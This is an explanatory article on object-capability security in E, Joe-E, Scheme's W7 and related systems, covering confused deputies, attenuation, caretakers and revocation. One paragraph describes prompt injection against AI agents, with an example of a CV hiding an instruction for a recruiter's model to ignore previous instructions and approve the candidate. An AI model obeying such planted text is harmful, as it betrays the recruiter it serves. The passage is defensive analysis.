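# Object-capability languages, attenuation and membranes in E, Caja and secure JavaScript

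## What an object capability is and the problem it answers

An object capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that names the object and gives the right to use it. In computer security, it is one way to decide which programs may do what. An object, in the ordinary programming sense used here, is a bundle of code and private data that responds to messages. Files, network connections and windows on the screen can all be objects. "Unforgeable" means that a program cannot make up a reference to something it has no access to. A C++ program can, because the language lets a programmer turn any integer into a memory address. Java and Smalltalk do not allow this, as Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) points out.

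In an object-capability language, a program can affect things outside itself only through references. Whoever starts the program decides what it can do by choosing which references to give it.

### Programs that run with all their user's rights

Mainstream operating systems keep an access list for each file or device, recording which users may do what with it, and they treat everything a program does as an act of the user who started it. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), the dissertation that presents the language E, uses Solitaire to illustrate the problem. The card game needs only processor time and memory, a window to draw in, the clicks aimed at that window, and one file for the score, but it gets all of its user's permissions. It can delete any file the user can delete, search the user's email for something to sell, or install a back door and send spam. Even if the game's programmers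 are honest, an attacker who exploits a bug in it gains the same power.

A program has this kind of power, called ambient authority, because of who runs it or where it runs, not because anyone gave it a reference. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens when the right person walks up. The Unix call that opens a file works this way. The program supplies a file name but no credential, and whether the call succeeds depends on who is running the program.

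The rule of least authority is that each component gets only the authority its task needs, but this is hard to apply. In 2006, a user could run Solitaire as an application with full authority or as an applet with almost none, and the applet could not even save a score to a file the user chose. Sandboxes with a policy file allow something in between, but the policy is fixed when the program starts, and the authority a program needs changes as it runs. For example, someone installing a word processor doesn't know which documents they will open next year. Asking the user to confirm each action has also worked poorly. Habitat Chronicles describes people who learn to click "yes" without thinking, because it is nearly always the right answer.

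The same essay identifies a better source of information in what users already do when they pick a document in a file dialog. Current systems pass the chosen file's path name to the word processor as a string, and the word processor can then open that path or any other with the user's full rights. If the operating system opened the file and passed the open file to the word processor, the word processor would need no other file access, and the user would see the same dialog.

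### Two ways to copy a file

Unix already contains both designs. Miller sets them side by side in two commands that copy one file into another:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

When a user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) passes `cp` the strings "foo.txt" and "bar.txt". `cp` has to turn these strings into files, so the least authority it can work with is the right to look up names across the user's entire file system and to read or write any file the user might name.

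With `cat`, the shell resolves the names first. It opens `foo.txt` for reading and `bar.txt` for writing, then starts `cat` with two file descriptors, small numbers that a process uses to refer to files the system has already opened for it. `cat` needs to read the first file and write to the second, and it needs no other access to the file system.

Unix runs both commands with all the user's rights, so in practice `cat` is no safer than `cp`. However, `cat` could work with far fewer rights, because it receives file descriptors where `cp` receives file names. A file name designates a file but grants no access to it, so Unix has to supply the permission through ambient authority. A file descriptor both designates the file and grants access to it. Ordinary object-oriented code already works like `cat`, since passing an object as an argument tells the called code which object to use and also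 lets it use that object. Miller concludes that such languages reach least authority more by removing features than by adding them, above all the features that let code turn a bare name into access.

### The confused deputy

Solitaire is dangerous if it is malicious or hijacked. An honest program can also do damage when it gets its permissions from one party and its file names from another. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

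1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. The company had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used, and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its own directory.
3. The company's billing records sat in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
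4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. The operating system found that the compiler held the license and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

In Hardy's version, the compiler had no reason to access BILL, but the license meant for STAT happened to cover that file too. Later retellings often have the compiler write the bills itself.

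Hardy goes through the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to files in other directories, but users had good reason to send output there. It could refuse only names in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to SYSX. It could refuse BILL, but other files were sensitive too. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing between its own license and the user's rights before opening a file, but some applications soon needed more than two hats. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions under which a program could open a file, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

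A tighter access list does not solve the problem either, a point Hardy leaves as an exercise. Suppose the operators replace the license with an entry that lets the compiler write STAT and nothing else in SYSX. BILL is now safe, but a user can still name STAT as the debugging file, and the check passes because the compiler is on STAT's list. The check tests only whether the compiler may write the file. The request does not record on whose behalf the compiler is writing, and the compiler has no way to specify it.

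In the capability version, the operators give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the user passes in a reference to the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler writes each kind of output through the matching reference. A user who has no reference to BILL cannot pass one, and typing the name has no effect because the compiler no longer converts names into files. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, applies the same fix to Unix by having a small launcher program open the debugging file and pass the open descriptor to the compiler.

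The flaw persisted after timesharing. *ACLs Don't* (2009), from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, traces it to interactions among more than two parties, where the access-list model loses information it needs as messages pass from one party to the next. One result is cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to, say, the visitor's bank, and the bank accepts it because the browser automatically attaches the login cookie.

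Capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack. A compiler that holds both references can still write through the wrong one, and Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries all its keys in every lock is open to confusion even though each key is distinct. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks in a programming-language setting and proved that capabilities cannot prevent all of them. Capabilities do rule out Tymshare's version, in which a user names something the user has no right to access.

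### Permission and authority

Permission is direct access to an object, while authority covers every effect a program can cause, including effects through other objects. In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write the Unix password file and a program called Bob does not. But Bob can send messages to Alice, and Alice's code writes whatever text Bob sends into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write the file without having permission, so checking permissions alone would not show whether the file is safe from Bob.

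The same distinction between permission and authority determines whether a capability can be revoked. Suppose Alice holds a reference to a third object, Carol, and wants to give Bob temporary access. If she gives him the reference itself, nobody else can take it away. She instead gives him a caretaker, a wrapper that forwards messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. Switching it off ends Bob's authority to affect Carol but leaves his permissions unchanged, because he never had permission to use Carol directly and still has permission to use the wrapper. An analysis that considers only permissions therefore finds no revocation, and Miller blames this kind of analysis for the published claims that revocation is impossible in capability systems.

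It also misleads auditors. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of every subject with permission to access a given object. Bob would be missing from Carol's list because Alice followed good practice and gave him less than a full reference.

Authority is harder to calculate than permission because it depends on what every program involved will do. Miller therefore settles for an upper bound. The crudest bound is calculated only from which objects hold references to which, by assuming that any object might do anything its references allow. Under that assumption, the wrapper might give Bob its reference to Carol, which its code never does. A tighter bound also takes into account the code of the few objects that Alice relies on. Neither bound underestimates authority, but using the first means rejecting many safe arrangements.

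### Three old objections

*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller and colleagues, disputes the claims that capabilities are access control lists in another notation, that they cannot confine a program, and that nobody can revoke them. By 2003, many security researchers believed at least one of these claims.

The belief that access lists and capabilities are equivalent is based on a table that Butler Lampson introduced in 1971, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each resource, and the allowed operations in the cells. An access list is a column of the table and a list of capabilities is a row, so they seem to hold the same information. David Wagner, a security researcher, agreed to go on record in the paper as having once thought them roughly equivalent. The reply is that the table shows permissions only at one moment, and omits both the rules for changing them and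 the way a program specifies which resource it means. An access list is stored with the file and identifies users, so programs need a separate way to identify the file, usually a shared space of file names, whereas a capability is held by the program and identifies the file. Access lists also have to name their subjects, which pushes administrators towards subjects they can enumerate, such as user accounts, while capability systems treat each running instance of a program as a separate subject. Rajani and colleagues have since proved that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

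In 1984 Boebert made a more specific argument for the objection about confinement. It concerns a system with two security levels, in which secrets must not flow from high to low. A low-level program stores a capability to write to a low-level memory segment in the segment itself. A high-level program, which may read low-level data, reads the capability and uses it to write secrets to the segment. Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning but reject its premise that a capability can travel wherever data can. Most capability systems keep the two separate, so the high-level program can be allowed to read data from the segment but not capabilities, and the attack then fails because the program can't obtain the capability to write. Boebert's result does hold where a capability is just a string of bits, as in the Amoeba operating system. In object-capability systems, the sender must also already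 hold a reference to the recipient in order to pass a reference on, so two groups of objects with no connection between them can never become connected. Karger wrote in a 1988 thesis of capability systems' "fundamental inability" to confine, but acknowledged in the same thesis that the KeyKOS operating system did it.

Redell described the forwarding method of revoking capabilities in 1974, and the CAP-III system later implemented it. Chander, Dean and Mitchell still called revocation infeasible in 2001.

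Miller and colleagues suspect that the popular comparison of capabilities to keys caused much of the harm. Anyone can copy a key and give it to anyone else, and one key cannot filter the use of another, so the second and third objections are correct for keys.

The paper did not persuade everyone. Miller told a mailing list that the Usenix Security conference had rejected it. Gutmann (2015), on a cryptography list, complained that anyone can "demolish" a myth with carefully picked examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. This seems unfair on confinement and revocation, since the paper cites existing systems and, for the EROS operating system, a formal verification. The complaint is stronger against the comparison with access lists. Only one difference in the paper's table, the joining of designation to authority, counts as impossible for an access list. The paper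 reports others, such as the coarse grain of subjects, as features of access-list systems "in practice", and a different design might avoid that coarseness.

### From Dennis and Van Horn to Hardened JavaScript

Van Cutsem's *Object-capability security for JavaScript applications* begins the history with a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn on computers that run many people's programs at once. They gave each computation a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to something, such as a segment of memory, and stated what the computation could do with it. In 1977 Tymshare, where Hardy's story takes place, produced GNOSIS, a capability operating system that became KeyKOS.

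Capabilities were linked to programming languages around 1973, when James Morris showed that the language Gedanken had the properties of Dennis and Van Horn's design. At about the same time, Carl Hewitt and colleagues published the actor model, in which a program consists of objects that interact only by sending one another messages. Miller's rules for how references spread restate "locality laws" that Hewitt and Henry Baker drew up for actors. These ideas led to Joule, a language for distributed programs. The company Electric Communities then added Joule's ideas to a restricted Java to make Original-E, which it used to build a graphical virtual world. E, which Van Cutsem dates to 1997, grew out of Original-E. In 2008 Google's Caja project applied the same approach to a subset of JavaScript, so that a web page could safely embed active content from strangers. Hardened JavaScript is a more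 recent subset, in which code starts without powerful global objects and can affect the outside world only through objects that someone explicitly grants it.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, other software performs it, and the result goes back to the model as further text. In a tool call, the model's output names an operation, such as reading a file or sending an email, and its arguments, and the software carries it out. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent act on an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the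 candidate. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no internal boundary between instructions and data. If a system makes tool calls based on the model's output, he advises its designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

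## How the E language makes references the only source of power

In E, every value is an object, including integers, and every operation is a message, so `2 + 3` is shorthand for `2.add(3)`. An object consists of code and the variables that were in scope when the program created the object. The function below makes counter objects.

```
def makeTally() {
    var total := 0
    def tally {
        to incr() { total += 1 }
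        to read() { return total }
    }
    return tally
}
```

Each call creates a new variable `total` and a new object, a tally, that uses it. Only code that holds the tally can affect the total. That code can send messages to raise or read the total, but it cannot lower it, because the variable is outside its scope and neither message lowers it. E controls access through scoping and messages of this kind, with no separate layer of permissions, and Miller sets out a model to show why that can be enough.

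### Objects, state and messages

In the model, an ordinary object has code and state, and the state is a table of references to other objects. The code runs only in response to a message, and it can use only the references in the object's state, the references in the message, and any plain data written into the code itself.

Three kinds of object are primitive, meaning that the model does not break them down into code and state:

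- Data, such as the number 7. Any object that can work out which number it wants can have it, so the model makes no attempt to restrict access to data. This applies even to a number that serves as someone's private key.
- Devices, such as a screen or a disk. They connect the objects to the outside world, and an object can affect that world only by sending a message to a device.
- Loaders, which turn code supplied as data into new running objects.

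Miller reserves the word "capability" for a reference to something other than data, since data conveys information but no access.

### Four ways to get a reference

Suppose Bob and Carol are two objects. Assignment cannot give Bob a reference to Carol, because it only lets him copy, rearrange or drop references he already has. That leaves four ways for him to get one.

1. Initial conditions. Bob already refers to Carol when the analysis begins.
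2. Parenthood. Bob creates Carol by running `def carol {...}`. At that moment Bob holds the only reference to her.
3. Endowment. Alice, who already refers to Carol, creates Bob by running `def bob {...carol...}`. Bob's code mentions `carol`, so Bob starts life with Alice's reference.
4. Introduction. Alice runs `bob.foo(carol)`. She must already refer to both Bob and Carol, and her code must choose to send the message.

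A reply to a message is also an introduction. The model treats a call as two messages. The caller creates a small object to receive the answer and sends a reference to it with the request, and the called object answers by sending that small object a message. Bob can therefore get a reference to Carol by requesting it from Alice, if Alice's code is written to return it.

From these rules Miller concludes that "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects with no references between them can never become connected, because no single step can connect them. A new object belongs to its creator's group and can start only with references its creator held. If Alice introduces Bob to Carol, all three were already in the same group. Garbage collection depends on the same reasoning. A language can safely delete an object that the running program can't reach, because the program will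 never be able to reach it again.

The Solitaire game from the previous section shows how to use this result. Suppose Shell starts the game. Disk gives access to every file, Mail sends email, and Window draws in one window. Score is a small object that reads and writes a single score file by sending messages to Disk. The references are as follows:

```
Shell -> Game, Window, Score, Disk, Mail
Game  -> Window, Score
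Score -> Disk
```

Window, Disk and Mail are devices that hold no references and exchange only data. An attacker wrote Game, and the references it might acquire depend on what an auditor has checked about the other objects.

| What the auditor has checked | What Game might come to hold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All five other objects |
| Shell passes on no references after starting the game | Window, Score, Disk |
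| The same, and Score replies only with data | Window, Score |

Before the auditor has checked any code, Shell might send Game a reference to Mail. Once the auditor has checked Shell, Game cannot get a reference to Mail, because no other object holds one. Score might still include a reference to Disk in a reply, until the auditor reads Score's code and rules that out. Game can create as many helper objects as it likes, but it can give them only references it holds. In the last row, the auditor has concluded without reading Game's code that Game has permission to use Window and Score, and that its authority also covers the contents of one file.

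### What the language has to leave out

The argument fails if a program can obtain a reference or cause an effect in any other way, so an object-capability language has to rule out four things that ordinary languages often allow.

The first is making a reference out of a number, as C++ allows. The second is reaching into another object's private variables. Java's reflection library, which lets a program examine and call objects it was not written for, can switch off the check on private fields. A log object might offer only a method that adds entries, but a program with reflection could still get the text buffer behind it and erase the entries.

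The third is a global variable that programs can change, called a static variable in Java. Two objects with no path of references between them can use it to exchange anything, including references. The last is what Miller calls a magic name, a name in the code that the system itself connects to some source of power. In Java, `new File("/etc/passwd")` turns a string into an object that can read, write or delete that file, unless the operating system or Java's security manager forbids it.

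Forgeable pointers are enough to disqualify C++ as an object-capability language. Smalltalk and Java have safe pointers, but both have mutable global state and magic names. Miller does not blame Java's designers, since they never set out to build an object-capability language, and he credits them with coming so close.

### Safe subsets of Java, Scheme and OCaml

Because the problem is mostly one of removing features, several groups cut down existing languages. Joe-E, for example, is a subset of Java. *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) describes a verifier that checks each source file and rejects code that breaks the rules. The verifier never alters the code it accepts, so every Joe-E program is also a Java program with the same meaning, and programmers can keep their usual Java tools. The rules forbid native methods (code written in another language, which can ignore Java's protections)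 and allow static variables only if they hold data that can never change.

Some of the leaks the rules prevent are hard to see. Suppose Alice calls Bob, and Bob passes a reference he wants to keep private to a third object, Chuck. If Chuck throws an exception that contains the reference and Bob does not catch it, the exception reaches Alice, who can extract the reference. Nothing in Bob's code shows that this can happen. Joe-E therefore requires exceptions to be immutable, which prevents them from carrying capabilities.

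The Java library needed more work than the language. Taming means removing or wrapping the parts of an existing interface that would give away too much power, and for Joe-E this meant listing the approved library methods. A reference to a directory should give access only to that directory and its contents. But Java's `getParentFile` method returns the parent directory, so a program with any one file could reach the root of the file system by calling it repeatedly. Java also has a constructor that opens a named file inside a given directory, but if the program passes null for the directory, Java treats the name as a path from the root. Joe-E's designers banned this constructor and wrote a wrapper that checks for null.

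Mettler and colleagues call taming a substantial weakness in their approach. They cite a security review of the DarpaBrowser, a web browser built in E, whose reviewers found that E's own list of approved Java methods included several that broke the rules. They checked Joe-E's list more cautiously but concede that they may have made the same kind of mistake. A single bad entry can invalidate the reasoning about references for every program that uses the list.

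Joe-E was meant for new code, and most existing Java does not pass the verifier. Still, its designers ported an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines, and they built the Waterken web application server from about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of ordinary Java. The ordinary Java can break any of the guarantees, so a reviewer has to read it as carefully as they would without Joe-E. When the designers reviewed Waterken, they began with the graph of references, as in the Solitaire example, and narrowed the result by reading the classes along each path.

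Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, needed fewer cuts. In *A Security Kernel Based on the Lambda-Calculus*, Rees (1996) built a version called W7, which relies on the fact that a Scheme procedure can use only its arguments and the variables in scope where the program defined it. W7 has no global namespace, and code that evaluates an expression must specify the environment in which to look up names. Rees also identified the standard procedures that users could not safely share. These include opening a file by name and, less obviously, printing without specifying a destination, since one user's program could put a fake error message on another user's screen. Scheme 48, the full system built on W7, gives each user separate versions of such procedures. It ran without any other operating system on four mobile robots at Cornell, where undergraduates, many of them novice programmers, could not damage the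 robots with their code.

Emily, a subset of OCaml, was at an early stage when Miller described it in 2006. Its modules cannot import the system modules that perform input and output, or define top-level variables that hold changeable state. Some useful wrappers have to forward messages of any kind, including kinds their author never anticipated. Miller found no apparent way to write these wrappers in OCaml, because it checks every type before the program runs. Java avoids the problem because reflection can handle such messages while the program runs.

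### Loading code from a stranger

So far all the code has been present from the start. To add new code to a running program, E uses a loader, which takes the code and a table of references and returns the only reference to the new object:

```
loader.load("def greeter {...}", ["out" => window])
```

The greeter can use `out` because the caller supplied it. If its code mentions `disk`, the name has no meaning. Newly loaded code starts with only the references supplied through the loader, a property called loader isolation.

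Miller's standard for loader isolation is a loader that a programmer could write in E itself, as an interpreter that carries out the code step by step. The interpreter would need only the code, the table of references, and the name and arguments of each incoming message, and would have no other power to pass on. A faster built-in loader satisfies loader isolation if the objects it creates can do no more than the interpreter's could.

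Java almost meets this standard. A Java program can define its own class loader to decide which class each name refers to, but Java resolves some system names itself, and some of those classes carry power. The J-Kernel, a research system, worked around this with a class loader that blocked the dangerous names, but it stopped working when Java 1.2 removed the ability to override them. Unix has the same flaw at the level of whole programs, since whoever starts a program cannot withhold some system calls from it. In the capability operating system KeyKOS, system calls only let a program use capabilities it already holds.

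E's loader breaks the rule in small ways. It resolves a few names, such as `true` and `throw`, that the caller did not supply, and it makes itself available to the code it loads. Miller accepts that this departs from the model and should be fixed, but considers it mostly harmless because those names carry no authority.

### Max's calculator and Cassie's accounts

Loader isolation protects someone who loads the code themselves, but not someone who uses an object that a stranger has already created. In Rees's example, Bart offers Lisa a procedure that sorts numbers, and she wants to use it on a list of credit card numbers. She passes in only the list, and the procedure sorts it correctly, but it also saves a copy in a variable that Bart gave it access to beforehand and can read later.

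In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described this as the confinement problem, the problem of letting a customer use a service without the service leaking the customer's data. Rees solves it with a third party, Ned, whom both sides trust. Bart sends his source code to Ned. Ned checks it for anything that could store or transmit the list, runs it in a fresh environment and publishes the result under his own name. The simplest check is to reject any program that changes a stored value, but this also rejects many harmless programs.

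Miller gets the same protection without anyone inspecting the code. Max, a manufacturer, has written a calculator program and wants to keep its code secret. Cassie, a customer, wants to enter her financial data and keep that secret. Before wireless, she could have bought a pocket calculator and seen that no wires came out of it.

1. Max and Cassie both rely on a function called `makeFactory` and a matching check called `Factory`.
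2. Max passes his code to `makeFactory` and gets back a factory. The function accepts only data, so Max cannot slip in a reference to anything.
3. Max sends the factory to Cassie. Her code declares that it accepts only a `Factory`, and E rejects any object that did not come from `makeFactory`.
4. Cassie calls `factory.new(state)`, where `state` is a table of references she has chosen. The factory runs `loader.load(code, state)` and returns a working calculator.

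Max supplied the code and Cassie supplied every reference, so the calculator has no connection to Max. Two calculators from the same factory cannot communicate either, unless Cassie connects them. Max's code stays secret because the factory accepts no message that would reveal it.

The check in step 3 has to come from something both sides trust. Rees explains in a more general setting why sending messages to an object is not enough to verify it. In Cassie's case, a counterfeit could forward her questions to a genuine factory, return its answers, and then behave differently when she uses it. E therefore puts an unforgeable mark on the objects that `makeFactory` creates.

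Cassie can also use this arrangement to defeat Boebert's attack, described in the previous section, in which a low-level program smuggles a capability to a high-level one. She creates two calculators to act as the low-level and high-level programs. She gives the first a function that writes to a variable and the second a function that reads from it. She declares that the variable may hold only integers, so numbers can pass upwards but E rejects any attempt to store a capability.

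Miller's factory is stricter than it needs to be. KeyKOS let a manufacturer build references into a factory as long as the customer approved them. It also had read-only references, which let Max keep updating the calculator's formulas without any information flowing back to him. But no version can confine a calculator already running on Max's own computer, because Cassie could not find out what else it was connected to.

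### When a reference is a string of bits

Within one process, E protects references by hiding their memory addresses from programs. Between computers, however, references have to travel as bits. E groups objects into process-like units called vats and connects them with a protocol called Pluribus. Each vat has a pair of cryptographic keys, and the fingerprint of its public key serves as its identity. When a vat first makes one of its objects available to other vats, it assigns the object a large random number. Miller calls this a Swiss number, after the popular idea that anyone who knows a Swiss bank account's number can use the account.

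Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are on three different machines and Alice sends Bob a reference to Carol. Alice's vat sends Bob's vat the fingerprint of Carol's vat, some network addresses where it might be found, and Carol's Swiss number. Bob's vat contacts one of the addresses and makes the machine there prove it has the matching private key before revealing the Swiss number to it over an encrypted connection. A program can also write the same three items as a text string that lets anyone who learns it use Carol. Someone can share the string by putting it in an encrypted email or reading it aloud over the phone.

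Bob still cannot forge a reference, because he cannot feasibly guess the number, and an impostor cannot pose as Carol's vat without its private key. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering messages. The rule of introduction still holds in the sense that Bob learns Carol's number only if someone who knows it tells him.

Confinement does not automatically extend across machines. Pluribus handles only messages, so Cassie cannot use it to check how a program on another machine was created or what it was endowed with. She has to decide whether to trust that the remote machine runs a faithful copy of E. She and Max can still use the factory, but only if there is a machine that she trusts to isolate the code and he trusts to keep it secret.

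Between machines that don't trust each other, E also loses the separation between data and capabilities. Within a vat, Cassie can let integers through and keep references out. But any channel that carries bits between these machines can carry a Swiss number, so Boebert's attack works again. Miller argues that no access control system could stop it, because a machine that gives away all its secrets, including its private keys, lets the recipient impersonate it completely. An experimental system called the Client Utility offered a partial solution by accepting a capability's bits only over the channel that capability belonged to. If that channel is a physical wire, copying the bits doesn't help someone who has no access to the wire.

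Revocation becomes less reliable as well. If the wrapper that Alice uses to cut off Bob runs on Carol's machine, a network failure can block Alice's command to switch it off, and Bob keeps his access. Miller's remedy is to have the wrapper switch itself off after it has lost contact with Alice for a set time. Bob might then have access for a little longer than he should, but not indefinitely.

A compromised machine can misuse every reference that any of its objects holds. Alice can allow for this by treating the whole remote vat as a single untrusted object.

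### Covert channels, exhausted memory and faulty platforms

All of Miller's results concern effects that travel through messages. He explicitly excludes covert channels, which carry information by means not intended for communication, such as how long a computation takes. For example, Cassie's calculator holds no reference to Max, but it could vary its processor use in a pattern that encodes her data, and a program elsewhere on the machine might be able to measure that pattern.

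The model also does not stop a program from using up memory or processor time. Ordinary operations in E allocate memory, so any object can exhaust the supply for its whole vat, and an endless loop stops every other object there. E therefore aims only to ensure that misbehaving clients can never make an object serve its other clients wrongly, though they may be able to stop it from serving them. Joe-E sets no limits on computation either. In Scheme 48, a program can take a larger share of the processor by starting more threads, and Rees lists memory quotas among the features still to be built.

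An attacker can also corrupt data by exhausting memory. The attacker might use up nearly all the memory and then call an object, so that the object runs out halfway through an update and leaves its data inconsistent. If the attacker's code kept running, it could exploit the inconsistency. Joe-E therefore prevents code from continuing after such an error. It forbids Java's `finally` blocks because they would still run after the error.

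Security also depends on the language implementation, because a flaw there exposes every program that runs on it. Scheme 48 skips some bounds checks for speed and relies on its compiler never to produce an instruction that reads past the end of an object. Its debugger can look inside any procedure, so anyone allowed to use it can get past every protection boundary. Disabling the debugger prevents this, but Rees would prefer the kernel to offer a safe way to examine procedures, so that a debugger would need no special privileges. He accepts that some trust is unavoidable. Bart and Lisa have to trust their machine's administrator, who trusts the manufacturer, who trusts the chip factories, who trust the solid-state physicists.

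## Wrappers that pass on less than they hold

Anyone who holds a reference to an object in E can send it any message it responds to, for as long as they like. E has no way to mark a reference as read-only or give it an expiry date. If Alice wants to give Bob less access than she has, she writes a new object that keeps her reference in a private variable and responds to fewer messages, then gives Bob a reference to the new object. Passing on a wrapper that allows less than the reference behind it is called attenuation. The wrapper is an ordinary E object, and Alice can write it without anyone's permission.

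Miller treats writing a wrapper as a form of abstraction like any other. Defining a wrapper adds to the kinds of access a program can grant, just as defining a point type adds to the kinds of data it can handle. He also thinks wrappers put fewer people at risk. Where only the operating system can enforce access rules, a new kind of rule requires new operating system code, and a bug in that code endangers everyone. But only Alice relies on her wrapper, and a bug in it can leak at most what she put inside it.

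### One file, narrowed in stages

Suppose Alice is a bookkeeping program that holds a directory called `papers`, and Bob is a plug-in that draws charts from a ledger stored there. File objects accept three messages: `getText` returns the contents, `setText` replaces them, and `delete` removes the file.

Alice could call `bob.draw(papers)`. Bob could then read, change or delete every file in the directory, add new ones, and pass the directory to any other object he can reach.

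Her first improvement is to look up the file herself:

```
def ledger := papers["ledger.txt"]
bob.draw(ledger)
```

Bob can still read, overwrite and delete the ledger, but he can no longer reach the other files. This works only if a file object has no message that returns its directory. Java's `getParentFile` does return it, a leak that Joe-E's designers had to close. Alice has not written a wrapper yet, because the directory already provides a weaker object for each file.

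For read-only access, she does need one:

```
def makeReader(file) {
    def reader {
        to getText() { return file.getText() }
    }
    return reader
}
```

Bob now gets `makeReader(ledger)`. He can read the ledger, including any later version, as often as he likes, and share the reader with others. If he sends the reader `setText` or `delete`, E reports that the object has no such method. The file itself is in the variable `file`, which is outside Bob's scope.

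The same technique would be easy to get wrong for a directory. If a "read-only directory" drops the messages for adding and removing files but still returns ordinary file objects from lookups, its holder can overwrite any file in it. To prevent this, the directory wrapper must also return each file in a read-only wrapper.

Next, Alice limits Bob to ten reads:

```
def makeMetered(reader, limit) {
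    var left := limit
    def metered {
        to getText() {
            if (left <= 0) { throw("no reads left") }
            left -= 1
            return reader.getText()
        }
    }
    return metered
}
```

With `makeMetered(makeReader(ledger), 10)`, Bob can call `getText` ten times. If he shares the object with Dave, both their calls count toward the same ten. A single read returns the entire ledger, so the limit does little for secrecy beyond restricting how many successive versions Bob can see. Alice's ordering of the layers is sensible because the metering code holds only the reader, so a mistake in its counting might allow an eleventh read but could never let Bob overwrite the file.

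Finally, Alice wants to be able to end the arrangement early. She passes the metered reader to a function called `makeCaretaker` and gets back two objects:

```
def [lease, gate] := makeCaretaker(makeMetered(makeReader(ledger), 10))
bob.draw(lease)
```

Bob can read the ledger up to ten times, until Alice calls `gate.disable()`. After that he can't read it, though he keeps any text he has already copied.

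### Redell's caretaker

The caretaker is the forwarding wrapper that Redell described in 1974. Miller's dissertation gives a slightly simplified version in E, and the code below follows it with small changes.

```
def makeCaretaker(target) {
    var on := true
    def caretaker {
        match [verb, args] {
            if (!on) { throw("disabled") }
            E.call(target, verb, args)
        }
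    }
    def gate {
        to disable() { on := false }
        to enable()  { on := true }
    }
    return [caretaker, gate]
}
```

Each call creates a caretaker, a gate, and a slot. The caretaker and the gate are visible in the code, while E creates the slot to store the variable `on`, as it does for every changeable variable. The caretaker and the gate were both created in the scope of `on`, so they share its slot, and no other object has a reference to it. Alice receives the caretaker and the gate, gives Bob the caretaker under the name `lease`, and keeps the gate.

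Suppose Bob now calls `lease.getText()`.

1. The caretaker has no method called `getText`, so E passes the message to the `match` clause, which accepts any message. It sets `verb` to "getText" and `args` to an empty list.
2. The caretaker checks `on`, which is true.
3. `E.call` sends the same message to the target, here the metered reader, which takes one off its count and returns the text.
4. The caretaker returns that text to Bob, who sees what he would have seen without a caretaker.

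When Alice calls `gate.disable()`, the slot changes to false. Bob still holds `lease` and can still send it messages, but the check in step 2 fails, so he gets an error and the target receives nothing. If he has passed `lease` on to Dave, Dave loses access at the same moment. To cut them off separately, Alice would have had to make two caretakers for the same target.

The gate can only turn Bob's access on or off. Alice could give it to a supervisor, who could then end Bob's access without being able to read the ledger. A programmer who wants revocation to be permanent can leave out the `enable` method, or Alice can discard the gate after using it, since nobody can then set `on` back to true.

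The reader lists the messages it allows and blocks everything else, including messages its author never thought of. The caretaker forwards everything, so it works with any target, but if someone later adds a `rename` method to file objects, a caretaker placed directly around a file would forward that too. Alice's `lease` would not expose `rename`, because it forwards to the reader, which blocks it.

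### When Carol gives herself away

The caretaker checks only whether it is switched on, not what passes through it. This is harmless as long as the answers are plain data, such as the text of a ledger, but an answer can also be a reference.

Suppose Carol is an object whose `setTitle` method returns Carol, a common style that lets callers chain calls. Alice gives Bob a caretaker for Carol. When Bob calls `setTitle` on the caretaker, it forwards the call to Carol and returns the result, which is a direct reference to Carol. Bob can still use that reference after Alice switches off the caretaker.

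A direct reference to Carol can also leak through an argument. Bob might pass her a listener to notify when something changes, and her code might call `listener.changed(carol)`. The caretaker forwarded the listener without wrapping it, so the call goes straight to Bob's object and carries a reference to Carol.

Neither case requires bad intent on Carol's part. Many file interfaces have a method that opens a file and returns a stream, an object that supplies the contents piece by piece. A caretaker around such a file would pass Bob the stream itself, which would stay open after revocation.

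Miller states that the caretaker protects Alice from Bob's misbehavior only if she can rely on Carol not to give clients direct access to herself. Alice can check this by reading Carol's code, or avoid the problem by writing a wrapper that returns only text, like the reader. If she can't rely on Carol at all, she needs a membrane, which wraps every reference passing through it in either direction.

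### The security officer's list

Karger and Herbert's list of everyone with permission to use an object misses people who use it through a wrapper. If the ledger's contents leak, the security officer's list for it includes Alice and the reader object but omits Bob, who can read the ledger through that object and may well be the source.

Miller replies that this blind spot exists in every access control system. On Unix, for example, Alice can run a process that accepts requests from Bob over a socket (a communication channel between programs) and uses her permissions to carry out some of them on a file. The file's access list then names Alice but not Bob.

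The officer can instead bound Bob's authority, as the auditor did for Solitaire. He follows the references from Bob through `lease` and two more wrappers to the file, reads the wrappers' code, finds that they return only text, and concludes that Bob can read the ledger but cannot change it.

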